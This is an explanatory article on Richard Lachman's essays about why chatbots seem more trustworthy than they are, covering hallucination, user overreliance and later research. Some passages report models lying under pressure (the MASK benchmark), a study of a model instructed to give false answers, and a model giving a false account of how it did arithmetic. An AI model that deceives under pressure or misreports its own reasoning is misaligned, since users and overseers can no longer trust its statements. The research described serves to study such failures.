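# Richard Lachman's essays on ChatGPT and generative AI

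## Who is Richard Lachman, and what has he written about AI?

Richard Lachman is a media producer and a professor of digital media at Toronto Metropolitan University in Canada. He writes essays for general readers about how digital technology affects its users. Two are about chatbots, programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that answer questions in fluent written language. The first, from April 2023, is about why ChatGPT seems more trustworthy than it is. The second, from May 2026, is about chatbots that shape their users' opinions. He also wrote a January 2018 essay on the training of scientists and engineers, and a book, *Digital Wisdom*, which came out in February 2026.

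### Career

Lachman trained as a computer scientist and then moved towards film and storytelling. According to his World Economic Forum biography, *Richard Lachman*, he has a bachelor's degree in computer science from MIT, a master's from the "Interactive Cinema" group of the MIT Media Lab, and a doctorate from the University of New England in Australia. He also won a Gemini, a Canadian television award, as a producer. His entry in Toronto Metropolitan University's directory of experts, also titled *Richard Lachman*, lists work with Discovery Channel Canada, the broadcasters CTV and CityTV, and the National Film Board, as well as work on computer games that shipped millions of copies.

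The university was called Ryerson until 2022, and older pages about Lachman use that name. He teaches in its RTA School of Media, directs the Experiential Media Institute and runs Zone Learning, a network of ten incubators for new ventures.

Lachman's academic publications are mostly about designing things. Toronto Metropolitan University's faculty page *Richard Lachman* lists his interests as including the ethics of AI, games, virtual reality and digital documentary. Its list of publications ends in 2022 and includes a study of virtual tourism for older people in residential care, a virtual-reality rhythm game for teaching emotional regulation, a game for children in voice therapy, and a 2020 book chapter with M. Joffe on uses of AI in media and entertainment. None of the listed publications measures how often a language model errs or how well it persuades. On those subjects, Lachman is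 a technically trained commentator reporting other people's research, so the figures in his chatbot essays are only as reliable as the studies they come from.

### The Conversation and the life of an essay

Lachman's essays appear first on The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. It started in Australia in 2011, and the Canadian edition opened on 26 June 2017, a little over six months before his essay on scientists. University Affairs' *The Conversation website, written by academics, comes to Canada* (2017) reports that academics write without pay, and journalists assign, edit and publish the articles. Member universities and foundations fund the site. Other publications may reprint any article for free under a Creative Commons licence, and the Canadian edition also had an agreement with the Canadian Press news agency to send stories out on its wire.

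Journalists edit the essays, which is a different check from peer review by specialists. Lachman's contributions are arguments, with phrases such as "I believe" and "I would like to see", and they cite research to support their case. They poorly fit the description given by Scott White, the first editor of the Canadian edition, who told University Affairs that readers would get "objective information, not opinion".

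Free reprinting also means that one essay can look like several. The text on scientists went up on the evening of 17 January 2018, going by the time stamp in Mayo Clinic's *STEAM not STEM* (2018), a newsfeed post that passed it on. Two days later it was on a social science site as Social Science Space's *Scientists in Need of Arts Training* (2018), and it also ran as the World Economic Forum's *Why scientists need arts training for the safety of society*. The "safety of society" in that last headline is missing from the original one. The 2026 essay went the same way, with a question in one headline becoming a "might" in the next. His essays, with their dates, are these:

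- **17 January 2018:** "STEAM not STEM: Why scientists need arts training".
- **April 2023:** the essay on why ChatGPT seems more trustworthy than it is.
- **May 2026:** *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026), which his university republished on 19 May and the Canadian magazine The Tyee on 27 May as *Your AI Chatbot Might Be Manipulating Your Behaviour* (2026).

None of the three takes the use of ChatGPT in classrooms as its subject.

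### "STEAM not STEM"

The 2018 essay came almost five years before ChatGPT, and AI is only one of its examples. But it matters for the later essays because in it Lachman says who he thinks should ask questions about a new technology, and when.

Lachman starts from C.P. Snow, the British physicist and novelist who gave a famous lecture at Cambridge in 1959 on the split between scientists and literary intellectuals. In Lachman's retelling, each side was happy to sneer at the other. The scientists were proud that they could not quote Shakespeare, and the literary intellectuals were untroubled by not knowing the second law of thermodynamics. Lachman thinks the split has deepened since, and that both groups now also face a populist distrust of intellectuals. He asks how universities can train scientists and engineers to engage with society when it is easier to turn out what he calls "cogs in the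 engine of economic development".

Lachman extends the "arts" in STEAM (science, technology, engineering, arts and mathematics) to include the humanities. He wants required humanities courses to do more than broaden science students' minds, and to be where those students discuss "morals, values, ethics and responsibility", including which problems deserve their working lives. He rewrites the opening of Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* so that the best minds of a generation shave microseconds off trading algorithms and plan routes for burritos delivered by drone. He observes that a graduate can spend a whole career on advertising software that reaches millions of people and never work on a question that matters much to any of them.

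Three examples from the news of the time carry the main argument:

- Software was helping to decide criminal sentences and job applications. It might be racially biased, serve special interests or rest on bad science, and outsiders could not find out, since intellectual property law shielded it from scrutiny. With deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots, even the developers could not decode what they had built.
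- Biologists were debating germ-line editing with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which passes changes on to a patient's descendants, and gene drives, which push an edit through a whole population far faster than natural evolution could.
- Scientists and governments were considering geoengineering, deliberate large-scale changes to the planet's systems to counter climate change.

Lachman argues that all three contain technological issues but "are not fundamentally technological issues". He sees them as ethical ones. A better algorithm, for example, does not settle whether a court should use a risk score at all. He also argues that the people who build such things have insights into the moral questions that nobody else has, and cites as precedent the atomic scientists who organised after the bomb to argue about its consequences. He therefore demands that ethics run through science and engineering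 degrees as "a common thread", and that students debate whether to develop certain technologies at all. He would also have developers work directly with the people their products affect. He wants scientists to count policy and social effects as part of their own job, without replacing policy-makers.

Lachman makes "no special claim to know the precise content" of the courses. He says that universities must develop it together, and points to a crowd-sourced list of computing ethics courses that Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado, Boulder, had compiled.

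The obvious objection is that Lachman gives no evidence that ethics courses change what engineers do. He concedes that graduates "understandably chase" jobs in start-ups and finance, which strengthens the objection because a course on values doesn't change what those jobs pay. An engineer who can explain algorithmic bias well may still ship the product because a manager wants it out by a deadline.

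Instead of evidence, Lachman offers a comparison with medicine. In the Tuskegee study, which ran from 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service withheld treatment from hundreds of Black men with syphilis to observe how the disease progressed. Lachman credits crises of this kind with helping to start the field of medical ethics and to establish informed consent, the rule that a patient or research subject must understand and agree to what is done. He says doctors now routinely deal with questions of rights and representation, and that the rest of science should too. This history is accurate but incomplete, because medicine did not rely on teaching alone. After the Tuskegee study came to light, the US Congress passed a law in 1974 that led to review boards with the power to stop a study before it started. Researchers needed a board's approval regardless of their ethics training. Medicine's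 example therefore supports combining ethics teaching with enforcement, but it can't show how much the teaching did by itself.

The objection loses much of its force on a more modest reading of the essay. Lachman writes at one point that scientists should be able to "credibly think about and discuss" the effects of their work. A course can plausibly teach that ability, and an examiner could test it. If the aim is that engineers will then refuse to build harmful things, he needs evidence that he doesn't supply. Lachman shifts between the two aims, and his talk of "risks to society" relies on the more ambitious one.

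He is also quick to assume that the humanities are the place to learn all this. He asks how else universities teach empathy, ethics and citizenship. One answer would be a medical school that teaches ethics at a patient's bedside.

### *Digital Wisdom*

Eight years later, Lachman returned to these themes at book length in *Digital Wisdom: Searching for Agency in the Age of AI*, which Routledge published in hardcover in February 2026. The publisher describes it as a book for general readers and professionals about AI, social media and data analytics, and how these affect privacy, individual autonomy and social life. A recurring concern is that companies and governments combine, share and act on personal data after it is collected, in ways not foreseen when older laws and principles were developed.

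The chapter list in Lachman's *Digital Wisdom* has two parts. The first, "Our Digital Life", has eight chapters on the current situation, including "The Evolution of Privacy", "Under the Influence" and "Trusting the Algorithm". The last two titles are close to the subjects of his two chatbot essays. The second part, "Our Digital Wisdom", is about what to do, with a chapter each on education, on governments and institutions, and on industry. The book sensibly treats education, the only remedy in his 2018 essay, as one of several, which gives some room to the laws and incentives that essay passed over.

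Lachman is still reluctant to prescribe. The publisher describes digital wisdom as "a mindset rather than a simple set of steps to follow", which may frustrate readers who want to know which law to pass or which product to avoid. When Lachman mentions the book in the 2026 essay, he singles out its discussion of persuasion, which explores how large language models can use information they hold about the world and a particular person to tailor a pitch to that person. The essay's closing line, "we don't just need innovation — we need wisdom", repeats the book's key word.

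### How a chatbot produces an answer

Both chatbot essays are about large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, a column in the Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper, described this as finding "the probabilistic connection between words".

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, usually from among the likeliest, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the whole calculation again on the slightly longer text. It goes on like this until the token it picks is one that marks the end of the answer. If $q$ is the question and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the answer as a whole is

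$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid q, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

which only means that each token depends on the question and on everything the model has already produced. During training, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers, of which there are billions, so that the token that really came next in the training text gets a higher probability.

A model with only this training continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Given one question, it might produce five more, as in an exam paper. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, until helpful replies become the likely continuation. The program feeds the earlier exchanges back in with each new message to keep the conversation going. Many current chatbots also search the web and add the results to the text, but they still generate the reply token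 by token.

The formula has no term for truth. After "The capital of Canada is", the token "Ottawa" gets a very high probability because a great many texts contain that fact, so the answer is right. For the birthplace of a minor novelist who is mentioned twice in the training text, no town stands out and a dozen are moderately likely. The program picks one of these towns unless further training has made "I don't know" more likely than any of them.

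The result is a hallucination, a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. Carter (2023), in *ChatGPT can lie, but it's only imitating humans*, described it as a grammatical version of events "with little connection to reality", and distinguished it from deliberate deception, where a program produces a falsehood to get a task done. In an early example from the British magazine Prospect, people who asked ChatGPT for their own biographies got glowing accounts, some of which ended with their untimely deaths, written as confidently as the true parts. Many biographies are obituaries, so a death is a likely way for a biography to end.

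## Why does he say ChatGPT seems more honest than it is?

Lachman published his first essay on chatbots in April 2023, a little over four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It ran under the title *ChatGPT's greatest achievement might just be its ability to trick us into thinking that it's honest*, and the South African technology site Stuff later reprinted it. The argument goes roughly like this:

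1. ChatGPT produces the statistically likely response to a prompt. It follows the phrasing, grammar and style of web pages, without any understanding of whether the result is accurate.
2. People have spent their lives talking to other people. When a program replies in fluent sentences and keeps track of the conversation (Lachman calls this a "conversational interface"), they react from habit as if someone had listened and thought about it.
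3. With that habit comes the trust they would give a competent person. Lachman leaves this step unstated.
4. ChatGPT therefore seems more reliable than it is. The interface, he writes, is "promising more than the algorithm-side can deliver on".

The first step doesn't establish as much as Lachman wants. A likely answer is often true, so we can't tell how often a model is wrong just from knowing how it produces text. His argument depends on people thinking ChatGPT is more accurate than it is, but he measures neither its accuracy nor how accurate people think it is. For the second step, he relies on his own experience of conversation. Most people who have used a chatbot will probably recognise what he describes, but that doesn't show how much of its output they believe.

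He does keep the two quantities apart, which is the most useful thing in the essay. He asks whether the output is correct, and, separately, whether people think it is. Researchers use the word overreliance for accepting a wrong output because one trusts the system more than its accuracy warrants, and it depends on both:

$$P(\text{wrong and believed}) = P(\text{wrong}) \times P(\text{believed} \mid \text{wrong}).$$

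Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gets 20% of its answers wrong and its users believe one in five of those wrong answers. Then 4% of its answers mislead someone. If a better model gets only 5% wrong, but users have grown so used to it being right that they believe four in five of its wrong answers, then 4% of its answers still mislead someone. So Lachman has good reason to want work on the interface as well as the algorithm.

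### Wrong answers in good prose

Lachman prints a short exchange as his example. A user asks ChatGPT for the capital of Malaysia and gets Kuala Lumpur (the exchange as printed has "Kuala Lampur", which Lachman passes over). The user then asks for 27 × 7338, and ChatGPT gives 200,526. The right answer is

$$27 \times 7338 = 146{,}760 + 51{,}366 = 198{,}126,$$

so ChatGPT was out by 2,400, or about 1.2%. Both replies are flat statements in the same form, and nothing marks the product as shakier than the capital.

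The error is also plausible. The number is about the right size and has the right last two digits, so a rough estimate wouldn't expose it. A reader would have to do the multiplication or know that the digits of any multiple of 9 add up to a multiple of 9. Since 27 is a multiple of 9, the product must be one too, but the digits of 200,526 add up to 15.

Lachman's explanation of such errors is less careful than the example. He writes that ChatGPT has no logic for doing mathematics and "simply pattern-matches" examples from the web, so it fails on larger numbers that it hasn't seen. He cites *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023), but Chiang's claim is subtler. GPT-3, the model on which OpenAI built ChatGPT, almost always added and subtracted two-digit numbers correctly, but with five digits it got only ten per cent right. Chiang pointed out that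 few web pages contain "245 + 821", so GPT-3 can't have memorised most of its correct answers. It had learned something more general than a list of examples, though not the rules of arithmetic, and it seemed not to carry the 1. This doesn't weaken Lachman's conclusion and may strengthen it, since people who watch a program get easy sums right have more reason to trust it with a hard one.

Anyone with a calculator can check Lachman's multiplication example, but his other cases take more work. A chatbot can mix real and made-up facts in the biography of a public figure, or cite plausible scientific papers that nobody wrote. He explains both by likelihood. Web pages about famous people often mention awards, and papers usually have references, so the program supplies an award or a reference whether or not it exists. The fake reference seems the worse of the two, because references exist so that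 sceptical readers can check a claim. One with a believable author, year and journal will reassure a careful reader who doesn't look for the paper.

### The pencil sketch and the photocopier

Lachman's best argument in the essay comes from his teaching. He tells his design students to match the look of their work to the stage it has reached. They shouldn't render a rough concept in 3D or print it on glossy cardstock, because people will take it for a finished design. A pencil sketch shows that the idea is preliminary, easy to change and not meant to solve every part of the problem. Lachman thinks ChatGPT's polished, chatty sentences are like glossy cardstock, and calls this "a trick a con-artist should use, not a computer".

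Chiang makes the same point with a true story. In 2013, workers at a German construction company copied the floor plan of a house on a Xerox photocopier. The three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy labelled all of them 14.13. To save space, the copier had stored a single image for labels that looked alike and used it for all three rooms. Everyone would have known not to rely on blurry copies, but the digits were sharp, so the copies looked accurate.

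The analogy is incomplete, though. A design student knows which ideas are half-formed and can draw those in pencil, but someone would have to work out which of a chatbot's answers are rough before styling them that way. Developers could easily make every answer look like a sketch, but then Kuala Lumpur would look as doubtful as 200,526, and users would soon learn to ignore the styling. Lachman says that developers have a responsibility to manage users' expectations and ends by suggesting that AI could have "a little humility", but he doesn't explain how to build that into an interface.

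He also thinks people may come to the machine already inclined to believe it. Here he borrows from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, who wrote of "algebraic intimidation". Lachman takes this to mean that the mere claim that there is mathematics involved can overwhelm our better judgement. Ellenberg's own use of the phrase, in Slate's *How Not to Be Wrong* (2014), is narrower. Many people doubt that 0.999… equals 1. A teacher can reply that 0.333… is 1/3, and that multiplying both sides by 3 settles it. The conclusion is true, on the standard definition of an infinite sum, but the doubters give in without anyone having dealt with their doubt. Much the same algebra can also produce nonsense. Let $S = 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + \dots$. Doubling every term gives the same sum without its first 1, so

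$$2S = S - 1, \quad \text{and therefore} \quad S = -1.$$

Ellenberg's readers can go back through the algebra and find the problem, which is that nobody defined a value for $S$ before using it. Lachman's "algorithmic intimidation" comes from knowing that a model has hundreds of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and this gives people no steps to check. Some people may believe ChatGPT because it chats like a friend, and others because they think of it as a giant calculating machine. A humbler tone might make the first group more cautious but have little effect on the second.

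### Altman's warning

Lachman says that the developers know about the gap. As evidence, he cites a December 2022 Twitter post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote that ChatGPT had severe limits but did some things well enough to give "a misleading impression of greatness", and that it was a mistake to rely on it for anything important yet. The technology news site VentureBeat also quotes the end of the thread, where Altman recommended ChatGPT for "fun creative inspiration" and advised against "reliance for factual queries". Lachman complains that a "stampede of companies", including Microsoft with its search engine Bing, rushed to put the early-stage tool into products for the public anyway, so as not to be left out.

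Bing is a good example for him because people go to a search engine with factual queries. Altman was at Microsoft in February 2023 to discuss the ChatGPT-powered Bing, according to a photo caption in Mollman's (2023) Fortune report, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman frets over ‘potentially scary’ A.I. tools*. Microsoft could have answered that Bing's chatbot looked things up on the web, which the ChatGPT of December couldn't do. That would help with invented facts, but it wouldn't change the assured tone in which the chatbot presented what it found.

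At the time, The Decoder, another technology news site, thought Altman's warning might partly be false modesty or "clever expectation management", but added that it was also true. VentureBeat recalled that at the launch he had been promising assistants that would soon answer questions and give advice. But Lachman asks developers to manage expectations, and Altman's attempt shows why that's hard. People could learn from a general warning that some of ChatGPT's answers would be wrong, but not that 200,526 was one of them.

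### Is it lying?

After describing the invented references, Lachman says that computer scientists call this hallucination and that "the rest of us might call it lying". This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay, where he insists that chatbots cannot think or comprehend anything.

Philosophers usually don't count a statement as a lie just because it's false. On the account that Markus Kneer (2021) sets out in *Can a Robot Lie?*, a typical liar says something false, believes it to be false and intends to deceive. In a 1981 experiment that Kneer describes, the speaker's disbelief was the strongest predictor of whether people called a statement a lie, and falsity was the weakest. The figure 200,526 is false but doesn't meet the other two conditions.

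Lachman's claim about "the rest of us" is better supported. Kneer gave 333 people in the United States a story about Ken, a hotel receptionist, who tells a guest that the manager is out, although he thinks she is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed. Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced robot. When the manager really was in, 92% of each group said that Ken had lied. So people will readily call a machine a liar. But the robot in the story has the right information and withholds it, and nothing in Lachman's example suggests that ChatGPT had the correct product and withheld it.

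Another 2023 essay in The Conversation argues, for a different reason, that ChatGPT's false statements aren't lies. Someone who tells you that it's raining takes responsibility for its being true, so if you discover that they were guessing, you may feel let down even if it was raining. Liars exploit this guarantee. ChatGPT can't give one because it can't take responsibility for anything. The essay compares it to an automatic sprinkler. If a friend promises to water a gardener's tulips and carelessly lets them die, the gardener can feel betrayed, but if a sprinkler fails to come on, the gardener can only be disappointed. This argument supports Lachman in one respect. ChatGPT's sentences look just like the ones people use to give each other such guarantees, so it's easy to see why a reader would take them that way.

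The programmer Simon Willison (2023), in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, defended the word "lie" that same April while granting most of the case against it. He agreed that models are "fancy matrix arithmetic" and have no intentions. But he thought that new users expect, from science fiction, an all-knowing computer that cannot lie, and that telling them "ChatGPT will lie to you" would correct this faster than discussing whether "hallucinate" or "confabulate" is the better term. He thought that persuading them the program has no mind could come later.

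This is probably an effective slogan, but it's a poor guide to when to be careful. Liars usually have motives, and there is no obvious motive for lying about 27 × 7338. Someone who took the warning literally might distrust ChatGPT's product recommendations but trust its arithmetic. They might also press it to tell the truth, which can work on a liar but is less likely to help with a program that has no better answer to give.

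Carter was already reserving "lie" for deliberate deception in March 2023, and researchers have since developed tests for it. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), researchers pressure a model to state a falsehood, then ask it about the same thing three times without the pressure. They count the pressured statement as a lie if it contradicts the answer the model otherwise gives. The benchmark has more than 1,500 examples, and *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) summarizes the result as showing that even leading models readily lie under pressure. Nobody had pressed ChatGPT to say 200,526, so Lachman's example would be a failure of accuracy, not honesty.

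Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, found a difference between lying and hallucination inside the model too. They told a small language model to give false answers to simple factual questions, such as the capital of Australia. The model had 1,024 attention heads, which are components that carry information between parts of a text. When the researchers switched off 12 well-chosen heads, the rate of false answers fell to about the level of the model's ordinary mistakes. Those mistakes remained, so stopping a model from lying in this sense wouldn't stop it from hallucinating, which is easy to miss when people use one word for both.

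Even the stricter use depends on knowing what a model believes. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), this is hard to establish, because a model's apparent beliefs change easily with context, and a model may treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

Lachman's four steps don't require ChatGPT to lie. The philosopher Michael Klenk (2025) makes a very similar case in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, also without assuming that the program lies. He argues that chatbots invite people to experience their output as if it came from someone with intentions. He thinks that conversational interfaces strengthen this effect, and that people can respond this way without believing that the program is conscious.

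Lachman's accusation would be somewhat weaker without the word "honest". He writes of software "pretending" to be reliable and of con-artists' tricks. If that description fits anyone, it fits the people who designed and sold the interface, since they could know that the answers were unreliable, while the program, by his own account, couldn't know anything. But he doesn't show that they meant to mislead anyone. The one developer he quotes told the public not to rely on ChatGPT, so carelessness is easier to support than deceit.

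## Have his claims about errors and trust held up?

Lachman's 2023 account of how ChatGPT does arithmetic no longer describes leading models. Confident wrong answers are still common, although some companies' models now give far fewer than others. Experiments support his claim that people trust chatbots too much, and suggest that the humility he asks for would help somewhat.

### From bad arithmetic to research mathematics

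Lachman wrote that ChatGPT had no logic for doing mathematics and matched patterns from the web instead. Many people had noticed that it was weak at mathematics, and Willison wrote that same month that language models "fail spectacularly" at basic arithmetic. But nobody could then look inside ChatGPT to see how it handled numbers.

Two years later, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined how a model adds. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A model's internal units are hard to read because each does several unrelated jobs, so the researchers trained a more readable substitute to imitate them. Its parts, called features, often stand for one recognisable thing, such as "this number ends in 9". The researchers then traced which features led to the answer for 36 + 59, and found two calculations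 running side by side:

- One was approximate. Features for "about 36" and "about 60" led to a feature for "the sum is near 92".
- The other dealt only with the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" led to "the sum ends in 5".

The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the answer the model gave.

The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 also became active in texts with no visible sum, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal started, gives the volume's year, 1995, so the model had to predict a year ending in 5. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding a 9 and a 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. A program that could only look up sums it had seen on web pages wouldn't behave like this.

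Lachman was partly right, since the model had memorised the last-digit step, much as children memorise their addition tables. But the study's method gave satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they published the successes. The study also can't show how the ChatGPT of 2023 arrived at its wrong product.

One result supports his worry about trust. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. They found no sign of this method inside the model. They attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to add through one process and to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written. Even a careful user who asks a chatbot to show its working may therefore get a fluent description of a method it didn't use.

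Leading models can now solve problems far harder than two-digit sums. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model set a record on the mathematics index of the research group Epoch AI. Before OpenAI released it, the model had helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

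Mathematics has become one of the easier subjects in which to catch a model's mistakes. Mathematicians and models can write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step and rejects any the model invents, so nobody has to trust the model's tone. A user who asks for the birthplace of a minor novelist has no such checker, and the invented facts and references in Lachman's other examples are as hard to spot as before.

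### Does the model understand?

Lachman also said that chatbots don't understand anything, which better arithmetic doesn't settle.

Lindsey and colleagues provide some of the best evidence against him. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered Austin. Features for Texas became active before it answered, although the prompt doesn't mention Texas. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. This suggests the model was combining two facts, though it also used some more direct associations between Dallas and Austin. If understanding consists in representing facts and using them flexibly, this is a modest case of it.

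Others think understanding requires something more. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a person who knew no Chinese could follow a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols and give perfect answers without understanding a word. On this view, a more elaborate rulebook wouldn't produce understanding, and finding a "Texas" feature only identifies one of the rules. A common reply is that the person and the rulebook together might understand Chinese even if the person alone doesn't. The two sides disagree about what "understanding" requires, so further success in mathematics is unlikely to persuade Searle's followers.

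Lachman's argument about trust doesn't depend on this claim. People who understand multiplication still make mistakes, while a calculator multiplies correctly without understanding anything. Users need to know how often answers are wrong and whether they would notice the errors.

### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual recall, from a firm that compares AI models, in subjects such as law, health and business. A model can answer each question or abstain, meaning that it says it doesn't know. The firm's "hallucination rate" is

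$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

The name is a little misleading, because the rate leaves out every question that the model got right. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a rate of 59%. Of the other 40 questions, it gets about 24 wrong and abstains on about 16, if we ignore partly right answers. So about 29% of the roughly 84 answers it gives are wrong.

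The 59% is a real figure, which Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. In late October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 50%. Two Google models did much better. The table shows what each rate would mean for a model that got 60 of 100 questions right:

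| Model | Rate | Wrong answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 24 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 4 | 36 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 2 | 38 |

In reality, the models get different numbers of questions right. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores abstentions. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48. Together with the rates, these scores imply that Carbon gets about 59 in 100 questions right and 5 wrong, while Opus gets about 65 right and 17 wrong. So Opus gets more right, but it also gives over three times as many wrong answers. Someone who can check the answers might reasonably prefer Opus, and someone who can't would be safer with Carbon.

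A low error rate is therefore not enough to make a model good, since a model that abstained on every question would score 0%. It is also imprecise to call every wrong answer a guess, because a model may repeat a false fact from its training text without any uncertainty.

Models have improved on this test. When the firm launched it in November 2025, even the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI had cut its rate from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, without losing accuracy. Artificial Analysis changed the questions in October and removed those that had become too easy, so the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's models have got worse.

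Lachman's complaint still applies to a model that gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it can't get right. But a rate of 4% shows that predicting text doesn't make such a high rate unavoidable, though a reader of his essay might conclude that it does.

### Why training rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that models guess because developers train and test them in ways that reward guessing. Three of the four authors were at OpenAI. The team asked one leading model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

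Kalai and colleagues start with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A model can learn spelling from many examples because spelling follows patterns, but nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, we should expect a model fresh from this stage to get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong, even if everything in the training text is true. The mathematics doesn't depend on the model producing one word at a time, so they think it's a mistake to blame hallucination on that, as Lachman does.

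*PhantomBench* (2026), a test that asks models about things that don't exist, accepts this account and adds that models invent most about rare subjects. Many of these are specialised terms in fields such as medicine and law, where people consult a model because they lack the expertise to judge its answer.

Later training sometimes teaches the model to reply that it doesn't have an answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", using an unfamiliar name, and it continued with pickleball. When they asked for Batkin's sport in a chatbot format, it replied with an apology and said it had no record of him. They found "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default and that familiar names, such as Michael Jordan, switch off. When they artificially activated the features that represent known names, the model assigned Batkin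 a seemingly random sport.

But most tests discourage this kind of answer. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while saying "I don't know" gives it no chance. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but might mark "I don't know" below an answer with some invented facts. So a developer who wants to top the rankings has a reason to train a model to guess when it doesn't know.

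Their remedy is to announce a penalty. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, its expected score from answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. With a threshold of 0.9, for instance, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would expect $0.8 - 0.2 \times 9 = -1$ point from answering, so it should abstain. Under the usual marking it would expect 0.8 points and should answer.

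This proves what the best strategy is under each marking scheme, but not that developers train their models to follow it. Google's low rates show that a company can train a model to abstain even while many tests don't reward it. The incentives are also changing a little. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave its recall test 15% of the weight in its main ranking, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for not hallucinating, so a wrong guess can now lower a model's score.

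Lachman mostly blames the interface for presenting rough answers as finished ones. If Kalai and colleagues are right, redesigning the interface would fix only part of the problem, because the model has learned to guess when it should admit it doesn't know. Even with web search, the usual scoring still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing useful.

Developers' use of human ratings links the two explanations. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate a model's answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, so the model learns to sound sure. The tendency Lachman sees in users, to trust whoever speaks well, may therefore also have shaped the model itself.

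### Do people believe the wrong answers?

Some early evidence comes from a university course in natural language processing, the field that produced ChatGPT. The teacher asked master's students to write short essays using chatbots and web search, after the class had discussed hallucination at length. ChatGPT did well on some of the work, such as explaining sports metaphors to students who hadn't grown up with baseball. But when the assignment called for survey papers on a search technique, several students cited the same nonexistent paper. It had a believable title and the names of two real researchers, but its link led to an unrelated article.

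Another student's essay put Robert Peel's Conservatives in charge of Britain during the First Opium War. The Whigs were in power when the war began, and Peel took office only in 1841. The students could have found both mistakes with a quick search. The teacher concluded that they were ready to believe much of what ChatGPT produced because of its phrasing and because believing it was easier than checking.

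The example is striking because these students knew more about language models than most people do, but it doesn't show how many of them believed the chatbot. A student with a deadline may hand in a reference without having any opinion about whether it's real, and the teacher admitted he should have asked for fact-checking more explicitly. There was also no comparison group of students working from, say, notes that were equally wrong but badly written.

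Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) measured belief directly in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* by showing people a model's answers to test questions, with its explanations, and asking how likely each answer was to be correct. They compared these estimates with the answers' actual accuracy and with the model's confidence, which they took from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. People overestimated how often the model was right. Their estimates also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's confidence did, so the model contained information about which answers were doubtful that wasn't reaching readers.

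Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. The readers were responding to a sign of effort that had nothing to do with quality, which is close to Lachman's complaint about students who print rough ideas on glossy card. This finding is better evidence than anything in his essay. Still, people might check a chatbot's answers more carefully when making a decision about money or health than when rating its answers to quiz questions.

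### Does humility help?

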